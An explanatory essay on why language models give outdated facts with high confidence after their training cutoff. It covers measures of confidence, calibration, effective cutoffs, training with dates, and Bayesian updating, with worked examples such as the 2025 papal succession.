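# Why AI models stay confident where their learned knowledge is wrong, and what that means in deployment

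## What is the difference between being uncertain and being confidently wrong?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, and the weights come to encode many facts, such as who runs which country, what a legal term means, and which version of a program is the newest. The training text ends at some date, and some facts change after that date, so part of what the model learned correctly is wrong by the time someone uses it. The model often still gives the old answer, with the same confidence it had when that answer was right.

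Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him. In the last days of May, journalists at the Finnish and Dutch public broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot "Who is the Pope?", and all three named Francis without expressing any doubt. ChatGPT correctly added the month of Francis's election, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply that called him the current pope. The answers appear in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the study, 22 public broadcasters graded some 3,000 chatbot answers about the news. ChatGPT also told the German broadcaster DW that Olaf Scholz was Chancellor, although DW noted in its own report that Friedrich Merz had taken over a month earlier. Across the whole study, the chatbots declined to answer 17 of 3,113 questions.

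These chatbots could draw on web pages as well as memory, which complicates the example. The EBU traced some errors to outdated sources and others to chatbots that misreported an up-to-date source. Newer products still make similar errors. *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, an informal Tom's Guide test from September 2026, found that Claude, with web search switched on, named the iPhone 17 line as Apple's newest after Apple had announced the iPhone 18 Pro. A simpler case makes the definitions easier to explain: a user asks a model in June 2025 who the pope is, and the model has no web access and was trained on text that ends in early 2025.

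### What the model brings from training

A model's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence about the case. In a language model the prior is stored in the weights, and in the example it puts nearly all its probability on Francis. Most of this prior still fits June 2025, since the pope still lives in Vatican City and cardinals still elect him. The part that no longer fits is the *divergent component*. The passage of time is one obvious source of divergence. A contract that counts Saturday as a business day is another, because the model learned the usual meaning of the term.

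A model's *training cutoff* is the latest date that its training data represent. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this date to define when a fact has *drifted*. Each fact consists of an entity and a relation (the Catholic Church, its head), with a timeline of correct answers and their start and end dates. The fact has drifted for a model if the correct answer at that model's cutoff differs from the correct answer now. The same fact can therefore have drifted for a model with a cutoff in January 2025 but not for one with a cutoff in September.

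When a fact has changed since training, a model can get it wrong in two ways, which earlier classifications of model errors grouped together. If it names Francis as pope, who held the office when the training text was written, that is *stale recall*. If it names someone who appears nowhere in the timeline of officeholders, that is *confabulation*. Both answers are false, but stale recall reproduces something the model learned correctly, so there is no obvious reason for the model to be less confident in it than in a true answer.

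A *confident error* is a wrong answer that the model gives high probability, repeats when asked again, or states without doubt. The definition includes all three because people use the word "confidence" for each of these measurements.

### Three measurements that go by the name of confidence

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) defines the probability of a phrase as the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. If a model gives 0.98 to "Pope" and then 0.97 to "Francis", the phrase has a probability of about 0.95. Because "Francis", "Pope Francis" and "Jorge Mario Bergoglio" all express the same answer, the probability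 of any single phrase understates the probability of the answer.

Another measurement is agreement across repeated samples, which is how often the model gives the same answer when it is asked the same question many times and picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If 19 of 20 replies name Francis, agreement is 95%. When the model answers directly, agreement should roughly match the probability of the answer. The two diverge when the model writes out some reasoning first, since each run may reason differently, or when the operator sets the sampling to favour the likeliest tokens. At the most extreme setting, every run gives the same reply, so an answer with a probability of 60% gets 100% agreement. An answer that is wrong in the same way every time is a *stable error*.

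Stated confidence is the number a model writes when a user asks how sure it is. The model generates that number the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process forces a written "95%" to match the probability the model gave to its answer.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, measured stated confidence and accuracy in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models. Their GPT-4o results show that stated confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. When the model had only the question to go on, its average stated confidence was 0.925 on science questions, where it got 73% right; 0.915 on trivia, where it got 94% right; and 0.924 on school arithmetic problems, where it got 24% right. The arithmetic score was low because the model had no worked explanation to use; with one, it rose to 97%.

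In the same experiment, the measures of confidence moved in different directions. In one condition, Kim and colleagues added a passage that reached the right answer by luck, through a guess or a vague memory. GPT-4o's stated confidence dropped a little on all three sets of questions, but across the whole experiment, token probability and sample agreement tended to rise a little with such passages. An engineer reading token probabilities and a user reading the stated confidence could have drawn opposite conclusions from the same text.

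Researchers still measure probability-based confidence and stated confidence separately. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) reports results for each, with broadly similar trends and some differences in which methods help. It scores any reply that lacks a readable answer or a readable confidence number as wrong with maximum confidence, so its confident errors include formatting mistakes.

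Most users never ask a model for a numerical confidence estimate, so they can judge its confidence only by its tone, which tells them little about whether an answer is correct. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil-language model of that name. When its developers asked who leads the government of Tamil Nadu, the model named a person as the present Chief Minister, without a date or a source, and added that the government was doing well. The developers did not score whether the name was correct, and a reader could not have guessed from the wording. A date lets readers see how old a claim is. For example, a sample text in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) opens with "As of my knowledge cutoff in December 2023" before it names Rishi Sunak as British Prime Minister. A polished answer may even mislead readers. The start-up Forum AI found in May 2026 that the most professional-looking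 answers were the most likely to contain buried factual errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI used its own AI model as the grader, so the finding needs some caution.

For the pope question, all three measurements may well be high. For example, the model might give Francis a probability of 95%, name him in 19 out of 20 runs and write that it is 95% sure. Their agreement adds no evidence about who is pope now, since all three come from the same outdated weights.

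### What a confident error costs

Two quantities make the comparison with ignorance exact. *Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

and it is largest when all the answers are equally likely. *Log loss* measures how badly a prediction turned out. It is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the true answer.

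Suppose a model is asked which of ten men is pope. A model that knows nothing about them is uncertain and gives each a 10% probability, while a model with outdated knowledge is confidently wrong, giving Francis 99% and the correct answer, Leo XIV, 1%.

| | Entropy | Log loss while Francis is pope | Log loss once Leo XIV is pope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant model: 10% on each of ten | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
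| Outdated model: 99% Francis, 1% Leo | 0.06 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The ignorant model's loss is $\ln 10 = 2.30$ whoever is pope. The outdated model's loss after the succession is $-\ln 0.01 = 4.61$, twice as much. That loss grows without limit as the probability the model gives Leo approaches zero, and at one in a million it is 13.8.

Entropy is also the average log loss a model would have if its own probabilities were correct. The ignorant model's entropy and actual loss are both 2.30. The outdated model's entropy is 0.06, but its actual loss is 4.61, about 80 times as high. Someone who sees only the models' probabilities can tell that the ignorant model is of no use on this question, but the outdated model will look like an excellent source.

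This matters in practice because many systems use a model's confidence to decide which answers a person should check. Suppose a help desk sends every answer below 80% confidence to its staff. They would look up the answer that the ignorant model guessed with 10% confidence, but the outdated model's wrong answer, at 99% confidence, would go straight to the customer.

Over many questions of this kind, the outdated model still has a lower average loss than the ignorant model as long as fewer than about half of the facts have changed. If one in ten has changed, the outdated model's average loss is 0.47 and the ignorant model's is 2.30. A model that put 90% on each old answer and 10% on its successor would do better than either, with an average loss of 0.33. The outdated model does worse because it assigns only a 1% chance to each fact having changed, when the actual rate in this example is 10%.

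### How an average hides the facts that changed

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy over a set of questions. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Calibration is the usual test of whether people can trust a model's confidence, but a model can pass it and still fail badly on questions about facts that have changed.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with 95% confidence, and gets 950 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Then a random 100 of the 1,000 facts change while the model stays the same. The model had answered about 95 of those 100 correctly, so about 855 of its answers are still right, ignoring any old mistakes that the changes happen to make correct.

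| | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 95% |
| After: all questions | 1,000 | 855 | 85.5% | 95% |
| After: unchanged facts | 900 | 855 | 95% | 95% |
| After: changed facts | 100 | about 0 | about 0% | 95% |

Overall, the model has become overconfident by 9.5 points, but the whole increase comes from 100 of the 1,000 questions, where it is 95% confident and nearly always wrong. On the other 900, it is as well calibrated as ever.

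A model can be calibrated over a whole set of questions and still be miscalibrated on part of it. Lowering all the confidences to 85.5% makes the model calibrated again over the 1,000 questions, but its confidence is then too low on the 900 unchanged facts and still far too high on the other 100, where almost all its answers are false.

The repair still provides no way to tell the changed facts from the unchanged ones. The standard measure of that ability is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a warning score ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example, every answer has the same confidence as every other, both before and after the repair, so low confidence as a warning of change has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Calibration and AUROC are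 independent. A model that gave 99% to each true answer and 98% to each false one would have an AUROC of 1 but very poor calibration.

The choice of test questions also matters. *Shared Doubt* (2026), a study of confidence across languages, uses a language model to filter out time-sensitive questions, and its instructions include "who is the prime minister of japan" and "who is the ceo of apple" as examples. This is reasonable because the answer key may itself be out of date. But the filter removes most of the facts likely to change, so a confidence score that does well on the remaining questions has been tested on few such facts.

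### Unknown unknowns

In 2011, *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, applied this distinction to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, using terms borrowed from Donald Rumsfeld, the former American defence secretary. A classifier's "known unknowns" are the cases on which it has low confidence, while its "unknown unknowns" are the cases on which it is confident and wrong.

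Their example was a system that scores web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. Hate speech makes up less than 0.1% of pages. If the classifier errs on 5% of each kind of page, a reviewer who reads pages at random would have to read about 20,000 of them to find one hateful page that the classifier passed as harmless. The usual shortcut is to review the cases on which the model is least certain, but this steers the reviewer away from every confident error.

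So Attenberg and colleagues paid people to hunt. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, submitted pages that they thought the classifier would get wrong, and the reward, up to 50 cents, grew with the classifier's confidence in its mistake. For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages turned out to be errors, against 9% in a sample spread evenly over all levels of confidence. For adult content the figures were 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors that the workers found were cases to which the classifier had given 100% confidence. (People who are paid to find such errors will find a lot of them, so this is no estimate of how common they are in ordinary use.)

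Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, illustrated how such errors arise with a made-up set of pictures. The training images show black dogs, and white and brown cats. Colour separates the two animals perfectly, so a classifier may learn to use colour alone and then call a white dog a cat with high confidence. The causes they list for this kind of mismatch include change over time and a subtle shift in how a task is defined, which cover the office that has changed hands and the contract that redefines a word. They write that confidence scores are typically not informative for finding these errors. Their method relies on the errors clustering. It groups similar inputs, asks a human for the true answer to a few in each group, and asks about more inputs where errors turn up. Outdated facts probably cluster too, since a change of government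 replaces a whole cabinet at once.

Video analysis models can also be confidently wrong. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) used simple consistency checks, such as flagging an object that flickers in and out of view between frames, and caught errors as high as the 94th percentile of the model's confidence. Monitoring based on uncertainty would have missed them.

Classifiers make some confident errors because of how they are designed. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* shows a classifier of handwritten digits that must label even a picture of a shoe as a digit, because digits are its only possible outputs. A language model does not have this limitation, since it can always produce the words "I am not sure".

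*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, has a section on systems that meet conditions unlike those they were trained in, and warns that such systems may "wrongly assume that their performance is good". Its examples include a speech recogniser, trained on clean recordings, that is highly confident in its mistakes on noisy ones; a medical classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that no human looks at it; and an autonomous agent that overloads a power grid because it confidently misreads a region as short of power.

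*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that a system under new conditions should often perform well, and should recognise when it is performing badly and then act cautiously or ask a person. An outdated model may well meet the first requirement, as the 855 right answers show, but fail the second on every fact that has changed. Several of the remedies the paper reviews assume covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. The paper calls this assumption very strong and untestable, and says it could lead to silent failures. The assumption did not hold when Pope Francis died, because the right answer to "Who is the Pope?" changed between March and June 2025.

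## Why does learning not leave a model unsure about what has changed?

A language model's training text is full of elections, resignations and new product versions, which could teach the model that such facts go out of date. Whether the model learns this and hedges accordingly depends on what training rewards and on how much anyone could work out from the text alone.

### What next-token training rewards

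During training, a program shows the model a passage and computes the log loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the training sentences that begin "The current pope is" continue with Francis, and the rest continue with one other name. If the model gives Francis a probability of $p$, its average loss on these sentences is

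$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

and this is smallest when $p = q$. If 98% of the sentences name Francis, the best possible prediction is 98%. The formula contains the training text and the model's probabilities, and nothing else. It has no term for how the world might later differ, so a model cannot lower its loss by preparing for a succession that the text does not mention.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a more general version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, and ask what happens if those probabilities are multiplied by a common factor and the whole distribution is rescaled to add up to 1. If the model's total probability for those texts differs from their real share of the training distribution, some factor other than 1 would lower the loss. A model at a minimum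 of the loss is therefore calibrated, at least in this limited sense. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this first stage of training.

This calibration is relative to the training text. Kalai and colleagues use it to explain why models invent answers about rare facts, such as a birthday that appears in a single obituary. They note that large models seldom err on facts that the text mentions often. The pope's name is one such fact, so by their account a model should rarely get it wrong, but this holds only until the pope changes. They mention only briefly that a mismatch between training and use is another source of error.

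### Covariate shift and concept shift

Any set of questions and answers has a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the input and $y$ the right answer. *Covariate shift* is a change in $p(x)$, the distribution of inputs, alone. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Snoek and Nado, 2020) gives the example of models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their accuracy varied widely at hospitals not included in their training data, partly because each hospital produces its images a little differently, even though what counts as pneumonia stays the same.

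*Concept shift* is a change in $p(y \mid x)$. The papal succession is an example, as are all the drifted facts in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*.

Which kind of shift has occurred depends partly on what counts as the input. "Who is the Pope in June 2025?" has one right answer that never changes. Most users leave the date out, but if every question included one, a papal succession would be covariate shift, because the inputs would contain dates that never appeared in training while the answer to each dated question stayed the same. Researchers who train models on dated text rely on this, as described below.

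### The two-worlds argument

Imagine two worlds that are identical until the end of March 2025. In one of them Francis is still pope in June. In the other he dies in April and Leo XIV succeeds him. A company in each world trains a model on text that ends in March, and in June a user in each world asks the model who the pope is. The argument that both models must be equally confident has four premises:

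1. The two worlds contain the same text up to the end of March, so both companies train on the same text.
2. Training is a computation. Given the same text, the same settings and the same random numbers, it produces the same weights.
3. Both users type the same question and supply nothing else.
4. The model's probabilities depend only on its weights and on what the user typed.

The two models therefore give Francis the same probability, say 95%, even though he is alive in one world and dead in the other.

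The same reasoning applies to every other measure of confidence. Entropy, agreement across samples, stated confidence and the activity inside the network depend only on the weights and the question, plus random numbers when sampling. Each therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 as a test of which world the user lives in, and so does any other formula that uses the same inputs.

Text written before a change can give a model reason to doubt that things will stay the same, but it can't show whether the change happened. Text from March may mention an election in May or an officeholder's poor health, but that text would be the same whether or not the officeholder was later replaced. Adding today's date to the question has the same limitation, because it is June in either case. To tell whether the change happened, a model needs information that resulted from it, such as a news report that names Leo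 as pope.

The argument compares the same question in two worlds, one where the answer has changed and one where it has not. It is consistent with a warning score performing well across different questions. For example, a model may give lower probability to the name of a state's governor than to its capital city. A score based on this difference would often rank changed facts above unchanged ones, because governors change and capitals rarely do. But the score measures how likely a fact is to change, so it would give the same warning whether the governor had left office or was still in post.

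### How much doubt would be right?

By this argument, a model must be equally confident in the two worlds, but it could give Francis 50% in both just as well as 95%. The most serious objection to the idea that learning leaves a model confidently wrong is therefore that a good learner would average over all the worlds that fit its training text, rather than assuming that nothing has happened. It would give the old answer a probability equal to the share of those worlds in which the answer still holds.

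A simple model puts a number on that share. Suppose a fact changes at an average rate of $h$ times a year, and that the rate is constant. Divide the $t$ years since the cutoff into $n$ short intervals. The chance of no change in any one interval is about $1 - ht/n$, so the chance of no change in all of them is

$$\left(1 - \frac{ht}{n}\right)^n \;\longrightarrow\; e^{-ht}$$

as the intervals get shorter. For an office that changes hands every two years on average, $h$ is 0.5. Eighteen months after the cutoff, the chance that the same person still holds it is $e^{-0.75}$, or 0.47. The table gives the chance for some other illustrative rates.

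| Average time between changes | Rate per year | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.02 | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 10 years | 0.1 | 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 78% | 47% | 22% |
| 6 months | 2 | 37% | 5% | 0.2% |

A learner that does not know how much time has passed can also average over the possibilities. If questions are equally likely to arrive at any time in the three years after the cutoff, the right confidence for the office that changes hands every two years on average is $(1 - e^{-1.5})/1.5$, or about 52%. Not knowing the date therefore does not justify 95% confidence.

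The constant rate is a rough assumption, since many offices have fixed terms and many products have yearly launches. A better estimate would raise the rate around those dates, but doubt should still grow with time, as it does in the table. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise defines a "temporal staleness" for each fact that increases with the time since the cutoff, and warns that a model asked for the current treatment of a disease may present outdated clinical guidelines as current.

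The objection refutes any claim that a learner *must* be confident after a change, but it doesn't help identify which facts have changed. Of 1,000 offices that each change hands every two years on average, about 472 would have the same holder after eighteen months. An ideal learner would give each old name a 47% probability of still being correct. It would be calibrated, but equally confident about the 528 people who had left and the 472 who had stayed. Even to do this, a language model would need to learn how fast each kind of fact changes and correctly account for the time elapsed.

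### Why predicting text may not teach this doubt

People mostly write about the present with up-to-date knowledge. A journalist who mentions the pope in a 2024 article knows who the pope is in 2024, so the correct next token is the name of the pope at the time of writing. Training on such articles rarely requires a model to predict what is likely to be true eighteen months after the latest information it has.

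It may even penalise the right kind of doubt. Suppose the model gave Francis only 47% in a 2024 article where the writer was bound to name him. Its loss on that token would be $-\ln 0.47 = 0.76$, while a model that gave him 99% would lose 0.01. To hedge after the cutoff without paying for it during training, a model would have to recognise from the question that the training period is over, and it has no training examples from after that point to practise on. (Training on articles in the order of their publication would at least test old knowledge against newer text, but the usual practice is to shuffle them.)

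Training text contains old and new versions of the same fact, which can make a model less confident. But this doubt reflects the amount of text supporting each version rather than the chance of a further change. If three quarters of the relevant sentences name a former minister and a quarter name the present one, with nothing in the context to date them, a model that matches the text will give the former minister a probability of 75%. If the minister changed after the training cutoff, the text never names the new minister in that role, so it lacks the correction that might have lowered the model's confidence.

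In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) call the blending of old and new an averaging effect. They trained a version of T5, an earlier Google language model, on news from 2010 to 2018 without telling it when each article appeared. When asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, it answered Janet Yellen, who had left the post in 2018. It also named Michael Bloomberg as mayor of New York City in 2016, more than two years after Bill de Blasio had replaced him. Dhingra and colleagues observe that the model often chose whoever was more prominent over the whole training period.

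### Effective cutoffs

Old text can outnumber new text even in a collection that looks recent. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dated Data* with 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles. They collected a version of each article for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured various models' perplexity on the opening of each version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, and it is lower when a model predicts the text better. The month whose versions give a model its lowest perplexity is that model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia.

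Models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, had their lowest perplexity for March 2020, as expected, since the Pile includes a copy of Wikipedia from that month, repeated three times. RedPajama, an open replica of an early Llama model, had an effective cutoff in the middle of 2019, even though its training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for the reason and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

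The old versions came from Common Crawl, a project that regularly copies a large part of the web. A crawl from 2023 contains many pages that reproduce years-old versions of Wikipedia articles, some from as far back as 2016. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. The developers of one dataset removed every page on Wikipedia's own site, but the dataset still contained Wikipedia articles because other sites had copied them. Deduplication could also move the effective cutoff earlier. This happened with the Pile, where removing the deliberate repeats of the March 2020 Wikipedia left the older web copies as a larger share of the data. Larger models had the same effective cutoffs as smaller ones trained on the same data.

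Perplexity on an encyclopedia article is only indirect evidence about answers, because most of an article's wording has nothing to do with the facts that changed. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested answers directly in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*. They asked OLMo 2, an open model whose data run to December 2023, about 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics or the latest German chancellor, and worded each question three ways. The base models, which had only learned to predict text, gave the answer that was current at the cutoff 4% of the time and an older answer that had once been correct 81% of the time.

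These answers were outdated even relative to the model's own training data, so later changes in the world cannot explain them. They do make some sense as text prediction. "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of" could come from an article written in 2009 or in 2022, so without a date, both Beijing and Tokyo are plausible continuations. The OLMo 2 models tested are small, at 1 and 7 billion parameters, so the 4% figure may not apply to leading models.

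Larger models can still have an effective cutoff well before the stated one. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them with multiple-choice questions about 2,226 dated facts from the American economy, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. The main score excluded numerical questions that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but it did no better than guessing on facts from after the middle of 2021. Monthly prices and interest rates are obscure facts, and the web may need years to accumulate enough text about them, so a model's knowledge of better-known events probably extends closer to the stated date. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for locating effective cutoffs, also cautions that a declared cutoff is hard to interpret in practice.

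An early effective cutoff makes $t$ in the rate formula larger than the published date implies. If a model's knowledge of some field effectively ends thirty months before a question rather than eighteen, the chance that the two-year office still has the same holder is 29% instead of 47%.

### What a model encodes about the date

A model that hedged correctly would also need some estimate of the present date. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models' use of verb tense gives quite a good estimate of when their training text ended. They gave models the words "In 1960 there" or "In 2030 there" and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs with those of present and future ones. Over 13 base models, the year in which present and future verbs overtook past-tense ones was within 0.85 years of the cutoff on average, while the Wikipedia method was off by 2.71 years.

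The two OLMo 2 base models were much worse at naming the current year. Their average answers were 2011 and 2016, and the smaller model's answers varied widely with the wording of the prompt. After developers fine-tuned the models on example answers, both named 2023 every time. Their training data ends in 2023, but a user may be asking years later.

Stating the date in the instructions, as many developers now do, only partly solves the problem. When van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model to expect a stated date, it named the year they had given it in 94.6% of 351 trials, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7% of them. Other models showed a similar split. The largest Qwen3.5 model they tested always named the stated year, but its tenses matched in only 53% of cases. Qian and colleagues saw something comparable when they told OpenAI's GPT-5 to answer as if on a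 past date. The share of questions on which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed.

Neither experiment tested whether a model lowers its confidence in an old fact when told that two years have passed. But both suggest that a date in the instructions can change what a model writes about time while much of its other behaviour stays the same.

### Training with dates

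Dhingra and colleagues tried to supply the missing information during training by putting a label such as "year: 2014" in front of each passage. They trained on news articles from 2010 to 2018, a million from each year. The model could then store "the chair in 2014" and "the chair in 2018" as separate facts. On questions about 2019 and 2020, after the training period, it scored 22.2 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer, compared with 19.8 for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The gain came from facts that had stayed the same, and no model predicted the facts that changed after 2018.

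Their tests of confidence are more relevant to the objection. They wrote 86 questions about future years whose answers had to be countries or large American cities, and sorted them by whether the answer should change often (the host of a basketball all-star game), rarely (the city an athlete plays in) or never (the location of the Space Needle). Then they measured how the entropy of each model's answers changed as the questions asked about later years.

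The baseline, a T5 model without the extra news training, had low entropy for every type of question and every year. Since it also did badly on questions from after its training, Dhingra and colleagues describe it as "confidently incorrect". Both news-trained models were less certain for later years, and least certain about facts that change often. The model with year labels did somewhat better for the first few years, and its entropy stayed nearly flat until 2022 on facts that rarely or never change. In a related test, its confidence in a correct 2018 answer fell faster if that answer had changed between 2010 and 2020.

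So a language model can learn something like the rate $h$ from ordinary text, even without labels, provided the text covers a long enough period evenly. (About 4% of the news sentences mention a year, which probably helps.) But the evidence is thin. Dhingra and colleagues call it qualitative, wrote the questions by hand, and point out that entropy also depends on how many answers are plausible. The questions also named the future year, so the models did not have to work out how much time had passed. In a more recent experiment, described in the next section, the hedging of small models resembled the hedging in their training corpus.

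Later work on dated training has concentrated on accuracy. *TiMoE* (2025) combines several language models, each trained on a different period, and switches off those trained on periods after the question's date. On its own test of time-sensitive questions, it was about 3% more accurate than ordinary models of similar size and gave fewer answers that belonged to an earlier period. This approach should reduce outdated answers for dates within the training data. For a question about next year, even the newest component is out of date, and the accuracy figures do not measure how confident it is.

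### Inputs unlike anything in training

The two-worlds argument applies to a question about the pope because the question looks the same before and after a succession. But a blurred photograph or a newly invented word differs from the training data, so a model could in principle detect the difference and become less confident. Several results from 2019 to 2021, mostly about image classifiers, explain why models often don't.

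Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of network becomes more confident as inputs move further from its training data. The proof concerns ReLU networks, which are built from linear steps and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. Take any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond some point, the scaled input stays in one region for good, and there the network's score for class $k$ has the form

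$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The gap between the highest score and the next therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$ (except in the rare case of a tie). The network turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so the probability of the top class approaches 1. With two classes and a gap of $0.5\alpha$, it is 62% at $\alpha = 1$ and 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$, although the second input may look like nothing the network has ever processed.

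The theorem does not apply directly to language models. Their inputs are tokens from a fixed list, which can't be scaled up, and most of these models rescale their internal values at every layer, which keeps the scores from growing without limit. But the theorem does show that a network's structure alone can make it highly confident far from its training data, without any evidence for the answer.

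More realistic changes to the input also leave models overconfident. A large 2019 study by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues, summarised in Snoek and Nado's article, tested classifiers on photographs with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. As the damage got worse, accuracy fell without a matching rise in the models' uncertainty. A popular correction called temperature scaling, which softens a model's probabilities until they fit a set of held-out examples, improved calibration on clean images but often made it worse on damaged ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks performed best as the damage increased.

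Even a fully Bayesian network may not avoid the problem. Such a network keeps every set of weights that fits the data, in proportion to how plausible each one is, and is uncertain wherever their predictions disagree. How much they disagree away from the data depends on which functions the learner considered plausible before seeing it. Suppose two learners apply Bayes' rule perfectly to thousands of points with $x$ between 0 and 1. If the first considers only constant functions, it will be just as certain about $x = 100$ as about $x = 0.5$. If the second considers all straight lines, a small doubt about the slope becomes a large doubt at $x = 100$. Francesco D'Angelo and Christian Henning argued in 2021 that exact Bayesian inference in neural networks likewise need not produce uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

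These results come from older models, and language models can express doubt in a way that image classifiers could not. Qian and colleagues ran a more recent test using economic questions. An inflation figure from after a model's knowledge ends is new to the model, so it has no older answer to repeat. In one version of the test, each option paired a value with either a claim to know it or an admission of guessing. Llama-3.3-70B kept choosing options that claimed knowledge for periods up to early 2023, as many as seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction. It claimed to know 38% of the facts, but answered 76% of the main set correctly when it only had to pick a value.

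## Does contrary evidence make a wrong prior uncertain?

An outdated model's weights don't contain the news that the pope has changed, but a user may supply it, for example by pasting in a June 2025 article that names Leo XIV as pope. The article contradicts the model's prior and might make the model unsure. Statisticians have long studied a simpler version of this situation, in which learners follow Bayes' rule exactly. Whether contrary evidence makes such a learner unsure depends on which hypotheses it considers, and the evidence can make it more confident in a false one.

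### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after some evidence $E$ arrives:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if $A$ is true than if $B$ is.

The outdated model gives Francis 99% and Leo 1%. Suppose an article naming Leo as pope is 20 times as likely to appear if he is pope as if he isn't, since it could be a hoax or fiction. The first article raises the odds for Leo from 1:99 to 20:99, or 17%. A second, independent article raises his probability to 80%, and a third to 99%. The entropy goes from 0.06 to 0.45, then 0.50, then back to 0.07. So this learner becomes unsure for a while, then confident in the right answer. Three copies of the same news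 agency report would not have this effect, because the second and third copies add almost no evidence.

A lower prior only delays the change. If the learner gave Leo one chance in a million, five such articles would still raise his probability above one half. But a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, since zero times anything is zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against giving a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

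Language models obey Cromwell's rule in the narrow sense that every token has some chance of coming next, because their probabilities come from exponentials, which are always positive. But a learner can also break the rule by leaving out a hypothesis. A learner that never considers a change of pope has to explain the article some other way, for example as a test or a trick.

### When every hypothesis is false

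*Misspecification* means that none of the hypotheses a learner considers is true. Suppose someone flips a fair coin, and the learner considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.3 or that it is 0.6. At first, the learner treats the two as equally likely.

Each head is twice as likely under 0.6 as under 0.3, so it doubles the odds in favour of 0.6. Each tail multiplies those odds by $0.4/0.7$, or four sevenths. One head and one tail together multiply them by $8/7$. Since a fair coin gives about as many heads as tails, the odds keep growing:

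| Flips, half of them heads | Odds of 0.6 against 0.3 | Probability given to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| 50 | 28 to 1 | 97% |
| 100 | 794 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | about $10^{29}$ to 1 | almost exactly 100% |

The learner is more certain after every pair of flips, and both of its hypotheses are as false as they were at the start.

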